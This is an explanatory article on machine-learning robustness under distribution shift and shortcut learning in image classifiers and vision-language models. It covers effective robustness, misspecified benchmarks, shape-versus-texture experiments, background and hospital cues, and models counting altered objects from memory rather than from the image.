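If a line predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data, researchers can ask whether a particular model does better than the prediction. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data predicted from a fit to baseline models. For ImageNet, the baselines were 78 models trained on its standard training set without special measures to make them robust.

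Taori and colleagues imagine two models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is the more accurate on both sets. To calculate effective robustness, take the line for ImageNetV2 as the baseline. It predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for model A, whose effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points. For model B it predicts 79.7%, so model B's effective robustness is −3.7 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a stretched scale similar to the probit, but the principle is the same.)

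A model can also have high effective robustness because its ordinary accuracy is low. For example, a change to the training method might lower ordinary accuracy by 20 points and shifted accuracy by only 10. The model would then be above the line but less accurate on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy caused by the new training method. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

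They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Besides ImageNetV2, their natural test sets included:

- ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A, which has unmodified photographs from the web that the network ResNet-50 had mislabelled.

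ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its makers selected pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Because the selection guaranteed ResNet-50's failure, that failure is not evidence about its abilities, and the failures of similar networks are only weak evidence.

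On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, almost no method for making models robust lifted them above the line. Training on far more data sometimes helped a little. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced an 8.6-point drop to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line.

Robustness to synthetic changes also carried over poorly to natural ones. Taori and colleagues studied models trained with special methods or extra data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted pictures and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples. A model that does well on corrupted photographs may therefore do no better than expected on new, undamaged ones. Synthetic tests can still help find individual pictures at risk, as Wei and colleagues found with photographs of screens and prints.

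The transfer was better for some shifts. On ImageNet-R, a network trained on heavily distorted versions of ordinary photographs had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were also unusually stable across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of clips. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable networks with ordinary training, so the extra stability did not make them more useful.

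### Why CLIP seemed to be an exception

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line on several of these test sets. It had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web and needed no training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. This looked like evidence of a general ability to recognise objects, perhaps gained by learning with language.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separately varied several possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the amount of data, its source, the use of captions in training, and the training objective that matches pictures to captions. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that language contributed little or nothing. On this account, CLIP's robustness was real in that it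 made fewer mistakes on unusual pictures, but it came from the training data.

The comparison may also be unfair if the models are compared on a dataset that is in-distribution for only one of them. Suppose a model trained on ImageNet and a model trained on web pictures both score 70% on ImageNet, while on a set of drawings the ImageNet model scores 50% and the web model 65%. The web model seems to have 15 points of effective robustness. But on new pictures from the web model's own source, the web model might score 80% and the ImageNet model 55%. A score of 65% on drawings could be what one should expect of a model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 80% on web pictures.

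Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They predict a model's accuracy under shift from its scores on several ordinary test sets, which together cover the training sources of all the models compared. Much of the advantage of models like CLIP then disappears. CLIP is still just as accurate on drawings, but effective robustness measured against ImageNet alone cannot establish that it generalises better from what it has learned.

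A more direct approach is to remove pictures that resemble the test from the training data. Two studies led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan did this, with different results. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed web pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. A CLIP model trained on the remainder lost accuracy on some test sets but still did well overall, so close matches do not explain most of its success. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead separated the web pictures by style, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. Models trained on only one style did much worse on the other, so much of CLIP's success did depend on training on pictures in the same style as the test.

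The two results are compatible. Removing the nearest matches to a drawing of a cow still leaves thousands of other drawings from which a model can learn how drawings depict things, while removing every drawing leaves none. CLIP can apparently recognise new drawings after training on others, but it is much less able to go from photographs alone to drawings. Whether this counts as the capacity to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles depends on which styles the claim covers. A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-R does not support the stronger claim that it can recognise objects in styles absent from its training data.

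### How a shifted test can reward a shortcut

Newly collected data can also leave a shortcut intact. Consider three hypothetical models that classify animals in photographs where the background usually reveals the animal. The first uses the intended rule, which goes by the animal itself and is right on 85% of images in every setting. The second uses the background rule, which is right on 95% of images like those in training, 90% in a mild shift, such as new farms in the same country, and 20% in a reversed shift, where most cows are on sand and most camels on grass. The third uses the background rule on a random half of the images and the intended rule on the other half.

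| Model | Like training | Mild shift | Reversed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half and half | 90% | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Background rule | 95% | 90% | 20% |

On the mild shift, the background rule is the most accurate, so a researcher who chose a model by its out-of-distribution accuracy would choose the one that ignores the animals. The accuracies also fall on a line, with half a point gained on shifted data for each point gained on ordinary data, so the results look like a typical case of accuracy on the line. On the reversed shift they also fall on a line, but accuracy drops by 6.5 points for each point gained on ordinary data.

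Effective robustness does not expose the problem, because it measures departure from a trend, and here the trend is one of growing reliance on a shortcut. If these three models are the baselines for a straight-line fit, each has an effective robustness of exactly zero on both shifts, including the model that uses the intended rule.

The example also shows how large a shift must be before the intended rule outperforms the shortcut. The background rule is more accurate as long as backgrounds match the animals on more than 85% of the images, so it remains more accurate after a shift that lowers the match from 95% to 86%. The intended rule becomes more accurate only when the match falls below 85%.

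Experiments with coloured digits show the same pattern. Researchers colour the handwritten digits of MNIST so that colour predicts the label in most of the data, but reverse the relationship in one part. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that several training methods kept high accuracy where the usual relationship held and did poorly where it was reversed. Adding another group of digits with the usual colours did not help, but adding a group with reversed colours, which contradicted the shortcut, made the gap between typical and worst-case accuracy much smaller.

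### Misspecified benchmarks

Domain generalisation is the attempt to train models on several sources of data, or domains, so that they will work on a new one. Many of its methods are meant to stop models from using correlations that hold only in some domains. But *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully done ordinary training matched the specialised methods across seven datasets. Either the methods do not work, or the tests do not contain the problem the methods are meant to solve.

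Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the shifted test. They derive conditions under which a shift will reveal reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. This condition distinguishes the reversed shift from the mild one in the constructed example.

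Salaudeen and colleagues then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark suites. Most of the datasets still showed accuracy on the line, so a model could score well on them while relying on a shortcut, and a method that removed the shortcut might even lower the score. This may explain why ordinary training was so hard to beat.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, inserted after diagnosis. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing the model on X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal this if those X-rays also came mostly from treated patients. The test would need X-rays of untreated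 patients with collapsed lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. Accuracy on the line is a reason for caution about a benchmark, but it does not prove that the classifiers use a shortcut. Their results would also fall on a line if they all used the intended rule with varying skill, as in the model of difficulty described earlier.

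The absence of a rising line doesn't prove that models use a shortcut either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data can make ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. A model that uses these features to fit the noise can do well on familiar data and badly once the features change. A falling line therefore shows that higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data, but identifying the cause takes a further experiment.

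A company that will use its classifier only on farms like those in the mild shift should still choose the background rule, and a test on that shift suits the company's purpose. But the same test is nearly useless for finding out whether the classifier can recognise animals.

### Averages that hide a reversed subgroup

Even the mild shift contains evidence against the background rule, but the average score doesn't show it. Suppose the backgrounds match the animals in 900 of 1,000 test photographs. The background rule is right on all 900 and wrong on the other 100, while the intended rule is right on about 85 of those 100. The model that uses the background rule has the best overall score but the worst score on this subgroup.

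Worst-group accuracy would reveal the failure if somebody had recorded the backgrounds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method for finding such subgroups when nobody has. It is called OODSelect and works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data, and measure each one's ordinary accuracy.
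2. Record which of the shifted images each model labels correctly.
3. Search for a subset of those images, of a chosen size, on which ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy have the most negative correlation across models.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

One of the datasets uses the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Across models, accuracy on ordinary test pictures had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on pictures from a camera location held back from training. OODSelect found 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.77. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining ones were more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

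The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied greatly in size:

| Data | Share of the shifted test set |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormal finding or none | 75% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 50% |
| Tissue slides: tumour or not, at two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 30% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 6% |

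The check on separate models matters because a search through so many images might find a negative correlation by luck. The correlation was also negative when the separate models had a different kind of architecture from those used in the search, though its strength changed. The method had not simply collected the hardest images, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often mislabelled. On random subsets, it stayed strongly positive.

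A shortcut can do worse than the intended rule on a subset much larger than the set of images it gets wrong. In the constructed example, the background rule fails only on the 100 mismatched photographs, a tenth of the test set. If a researcher adds 566 randomly chosen photographs on which the backgrounds match, the subset grows to two-thirds of the test set, and the intended rule still narrowly beats the background rule on it. Likewise, a reversed correlation on 75% of the X-rays doesn't mean that a shortcut misleads the models on 75% of patients.

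In the university's account of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of new data. This can happen, but the measurements are correlations across models. A correlation of −0.3 means a weak tendency for better models to do worse, with ordinary accuracy accounting for only about 9% of the variation. The X-ray result is stronger, with a correlation of −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, against 0.86 on the full set.

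The method selects images but doesn't show what they have in common. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could compare medical records. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. One pleural category made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The difference is real but small, so most of what sets the subset apart is still unknown. AI models asked to describe the selected images in other datasets gave inconsistent results. A developer can use the subset as a warning that a shortcut may be present, but would then have to alter suspected cues one at a time to find it.

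### Shifted data and current vision-language models

Salaudeen and colleagues also ran vision-language models, without further training, on the subsets that had reversed the ranking of ordinary models. The reversal disappeared, and the lowest correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, depending on the dataset. The researchers reject the inference that such models therefore don't rely on shortcuts. Because the models had no further training on either half of each comparison, both halves may have been out-of-distribution for them. Or both may have been in their original training data, since many of these datasets are public. Researchers can't clearly interpret the test unless they know what a model was trained on, and the same problem complicated the explanation of CLIP's robustness.

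Benchmark designers have therefore looked for pictures that are still unfamiliar to web-trained models. LAION-C uses artificial distortions. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a largely automated process, with a little human checking, to collect 40,000 pairs of an object in a picture and its category. It reports that current vision-language models do notably worse on these pairs even when the categories are common, so unfamiliar category names cannot be the whole explanation. The drop alone does not show whether a shortcut failed or the pictures are simply harder, for example because the objects are small or partly hidden.

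*An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) also found that CLIP and the visual question-answering model LLaVA did well on simple datasets even after a shift, but much worse on complex, realistic ones. In the same study, a training method that helped with one kind of shift usually helped with others. This is more encouraging than the weak transfer that Taori and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different shifts and measures of success. Taori and colleagues also subtracted the improvement that higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

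Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, using pictures that are difficult without any pixel-level tampering. One test was ImageNet-A, on which people score about 90%. Another used photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The models included several versions of "robust CLIP", which other researchers had trained further to resist adversarial examples. Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on both tests, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words. ImageNet-A's makers chose pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so the selection guarantees that ResNet-50 does badly, but not that robust CLIP does. Robust CLIP's lower scores are good evidence that training a model to withstand one kind of change can leave it less able to handle others.

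A third test used computer-generated pictures of animals, made from prompts such as one for green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. CLIP classified 38.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten animals. This result is harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues searched for prompts whose pictures would fool a classifier, so low scores are partly a product of the search. The search used CLIP's own similarity score to keep each picture close to its class, which is a weaker safeguard than asking people what they see.

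The newer model SigLIP2 did best in nearly all the classification tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may have been more varied or better targeted. If so, testing whether SigLIP2 can recognise objects in unfamiliar pictures would require removing a whole style of picture from its training data and retraining it, as Mayilvahanan's group did with CLIP.

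## Tests of which visual cues a model uses

Researchers have three main ways to find out which visual cues a model uses. They can show it an image in which two cues point to different labels and record which label it outputs. They can suppress one cue and measure how far accuracy falls. Or they can remove the image and check whether the model still answers correctly.

### Shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both point to "cat", so a correct label doesn't reveal which of them a classifier used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the two cues disagree. (CNNs are convolutional networks.) The experiment had five steps:

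1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They chose only pictures that all four networks in the experiment labelled correctly.
2. They combined objects with textures by style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another. This gave 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.
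3. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions explained that there was no right or wrong answer.
4. The four networks, which had all trained on ImageNet, labelled the same images.
5. The researchers set aside answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated what share of the rest matched each.

| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
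|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The selection in step 1 rules out the explanation that a network labelled the combined image "elephant" because it could not recognise the original cat, since it had already labelled that cat correctly. But the percentages leave out a substantial fraction of the images, which style transfer had made hard for both people and networks to recognise.

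Geirhos and colleagues also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both. The researchers concede that this is weaker evidence, because the networks had trained on photographs and may have failed only because such images were unfamiliar.

To find out where the preference for texture came from, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time on the conflict images, compared with 22% for the same design after ordinary training, so the preference was not built into the network's design. Networks apparently have little need to learn shape to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures, since one that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses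 for 70% of them, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

Training on ordinary and repainted pictures together also lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although neither set contained the corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's use of shape, which noise and bad weather damage less than texture. Later work suggests the repainting may help for other reasons.

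### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that three features of the experiment exaggerated the difference between networks and people:

- The texture cue was impure. It also carried colours and pieces of outline, so a boat with the texture of chairs contained recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared in one place. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all over an image, so the texture had more chances to affect the result.
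- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes of the 16 objects. The icons may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

These are reasonable objections to the exact percentages, but the experiment is still useful. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures chose the shape for most of the same conflict images, so the images did not force a convolutional network to follow texture. And the icons alone could account for the 96% figure only if their influence was very strong.

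### Preference and reliance

A more basic objection is that a conflict test measures a model's preference (which cue it follows when two disagree) rather than its reliance (how much its accuracy depends on a cue).

Suppose a classifier adds up points for each label and needs only one point to recognise an animal. Texture contributes three points and shape two. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two, so the classifier follows texture every time. If an experimenter removes the fur pattern from an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape still gives "cat" two points and accuracy doesn't fall. The classifier therefore doesn't rely on texture, even though it always prefers it to shape.

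A suppression test can also miss a cue that a model uses, because it measures whether the model needs that cue when all the others are present. Removing only the shape would not hurt this classifier either, because texture would still supply three points. An experimenter who removed one cue at a time might conclude that the classifier used neither shape nor texture.

The measure that matters depends on the expected failure. If a cow is in a bare white barn with no grass around it, whether a classifier recognises it depends on how much the classifier relies on grass. If the cow is on sand, the background suggests a camel, so the result depends on whether the classifier gives more weight to the animal or the background.

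### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues ran a suppression experiment with 20 people and a range of networks. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 classes, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
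- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges.
- To suppress colour, they turned the picture grey.

Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose from a list of written class names instead of icons, or answered "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy (accuracy on altered photographs ÷ accuracy on originals).

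| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have been mistaken for a bias towards texture in the older experiment. ResNet-50 did much better when trained with newer methods, so the weakness was not inherent in its design. But newer methods did not always help. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

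People can strongly prefer one visual cue over another without relying on it heavily. In the conflict experiment, they followed the shape on 96% of their shape-or-texture answers, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy after the nine tiles broke up the object's outline.

The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable than the one between people and networks. People and networks saw the same pictures, but the alterations to texture and shape differed in strength. In a check on 800 images, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the original texture by their measure, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. The network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling partly because shuffling removed more.

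That gap depends on the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable class as the answer, ConvNeXtV2's figure for disrupted local shape rose from 65% to 75%, about level with people. The standard ResNet-50's figure rose from 28% to 36%, still far behind.

They also acknowledge several limits. Shape, texture and colour overlap, so no alteration removes one completely and leaves the others intact. Shuffled tiles have artificial edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some newer training methods blank out parts of pictures, which may have made this kind of damage familiar to the networks. People who glimpse a picture and choose among 16 classes are also not using their vision as they normally would.

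The cue a model relies on most also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other collections and found that it depended more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. Even within ImageNet, 12% of classes did not follow the general pattern of greater reliance on local shape than on texture. The exceptions with unusually little reliance on local shape included zebras, corn and stone walls, for which surface pattern is a sensible cue.

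The two papers' results are compatible, despite their opposite titles. In both, a standard ResNet-50 depended on small-scale detail much more than people do, and different training reduced the difference. The papers differ on whether to call this detail texture or local shape. Neither these results nor the low error consistency between ResNet-50 and people on conflict images settles whether relying on such detail is a shortcut.

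### Image backgrounds

The background of a photograph, unlike an object's shape and texture, may have nothing to do with the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much image networks depended on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. The new background came from the same class as the object in one test set and from a random class in another.

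The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
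| Background with the object covered up | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The set with same-class backgrounds controls for the effect of pasting. The ImageNet network lost 20 points when the new background came from the wrong class, but it lost 14 points even when the background came from the right class, probably because of the rough cutting and pasting. The other six points measure the effect of a wrong-class background. For the network with narrower training, that effect was 14 points.

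Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made a network output the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, like an adversarial example, and gives little indication of how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error.

A network can use the background and still recognize objects well. The more accurate networks tended to do better both on backgrounds alone and on objects with mismatched backgrounds. Training a network on randomly assigned backgrounds made it 17 points more accurate on mismatched pictures but less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

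A mismatched background can impair recognition by removing a helpful clue or by adding a misleading one. The main comparison in *Noise or Signal* doesn't separate these effects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, includes controls that could separate them. It places objects alone on plain black, plain white or random noise, which removes the helpful clue without suggesting another object.

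### Hospitals as a cue in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied whether a network that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia would work at hospitals other than those that supplied its training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. The study became a standard example of shortcut learning because a network could detect from clues in an X-ray which hospital it came from.

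Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has far more cases than another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A are from patients with pneumonia, compared with 10 of 1,000 from hospital B. A rule that gives every X-ray from A one risk score and every X-ray from B a lower one would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance. A test on pooled X-rays would therefore make the rule look moderately good at diagnosis, though it uses no sign of disease.

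In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks did well on new X-rays from their own source but lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection, from other hospital systems. The second collection was not simply harder to diagnose, because networks trained on it did well on its X-rays and poorly on outside ones. The researchers had expected this collection to contain fewer misleading cues, because all its X-rays came from one region.

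If the benchmark is misspecified, even a test at a new hospital can miss such a shortcut.

### Medical questions without the image

Models that accept both pictures and text can take a different kind of shortcut by answering from the text alone. The simplest test for this is to remove the picture. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with six models and two sets of multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combined a short description of a patient with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of skin.

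| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

These scores are better evidence about the questions than about the models. A good doctor could also answer many of the questions from the patient's history, without the image. The results show that a high score on the JAMA questions is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

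Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" with no useful description. Random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, so it kept about 38% of its above-chance performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% without images. With 175 questions, the sampling error is about plus or minus seven points, so luck can't plausibly explain these scores of about 37%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when a question gives no basis for an answer, but it is marked wrong in this test.

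The models could have memorised some of the questions, which are public, or they could have found clues in the answer options. To investigate, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level of chance. This counts against the simplest kind of memorisation, since a model that remembered the right answer could still have picked it from the new list. It suggests instead that the original set of options contained clues. With images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, because unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out from an image.

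None of this shows that the models ignore the images they are given. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images with answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

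The scores also contain evidence in the models' favour. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it could be right on at most one, and its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 35% of the questions, changing its answer correctly when the image changed. The models apparently used the images, but not reliably, and could often guess the answer without them.

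### Familiar objects with unfamiliar details

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an image by making the image contradict what the model has learned about the world. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of well-known things, for instance by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Their benchmark, VLMBias, also includes altered flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

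Five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% across the seven kinds of task. The illusions raised that average because they were yes/no questions, on which the models scored 51%, close to chance. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%, and the models scored only 2% on animals with an extra leg.

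The errors are more informative than the score. Overall, 76% of the models' answers matched the familiar version of the object or pattern, which is the wrong answer that the suspected shortcut predicts. Hans made the same kind of error when he kept tapping until Pfungst straightened up. A model that was merely bad at counting would have spread its errors over other numbers. The answers were also consistent when Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times. The most common answer to each question appeared 93% of the time on average, although accuracy was only 18%.

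Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. The background seems to help trigger the familiar answer, although counting may also be easier in a cleaner picture. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just two points. A stronger hint, which gave examples of abnormal animals and warned that the next one was unusual, raised accuracy on animals from 10% to 61% for GPT-4.1 but only from 0.2% to 8% for o4-mini.

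The visual information may have been available inside the models. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, but the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. This supports the idea that the model detected the extra leg but did not use it. However, the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, and might have picked up traces of the editing instead of the number of legs.

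### Newer models on altered objects

GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 30.7% on VLMBias, with 85% on the chess pictures but still only 5% on the animals. By October 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had reached 83.6%, so the old average of 17% doesn't indicate how well current models can do on this benchmark.

It is less clear whether such gains reflect a general habit of checking the picture. The benchmark has been public since 2025, and training can improve one part of it without improving the rest. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn animals with various numbers of legs. Their accuracy on VLMBias animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent. Before this training, the models already answered ordinary counting questions about animals almost perfectly, so they could count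 but did not do so when the animal was familiar.

New pictures are a better test. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images covering 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the counts small so that trouble counting large numbers would not be mistaken for reliance on memory. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes.

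Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%. The score on ordinary images provides almost no evidence of counting, because a model can answer correctly by recognising a rabbit and giving the usual number of ears without counting them.

The errors again suggest that the models relied on memory. The familiar number made up 77% of the wrong answers. Each question had four options, so random errors would have produced it only about a third of the time. Models were also much more likely to give the familiar number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. This is also consistent with reliance on memory, since a missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to contradict the expected count.

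Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the influence of memory in several ways:

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered images | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 points | 16 |
| Warn the model that some images are altered | 4.3 points | 16 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 3.8 points | 4 |
| Strengthen the model's internal attention to the relevant parts | 3.3 points | 14 |

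The blurring result is useful because blur would normally lower accuracy. Here accuracy rose when blur made the animal harder to recognise but left its legs or ears sharp. The last result supports the claim that some of the needed information was already in the models, since the change only reweighted what they had. But 3.3 points is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model. All four gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images.

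The researchers obtained their main results with the models' reasoning switched off. They tested four models with reasoning on, all of them open models. The main results may therefore understate what the study's two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, can do in normal use.

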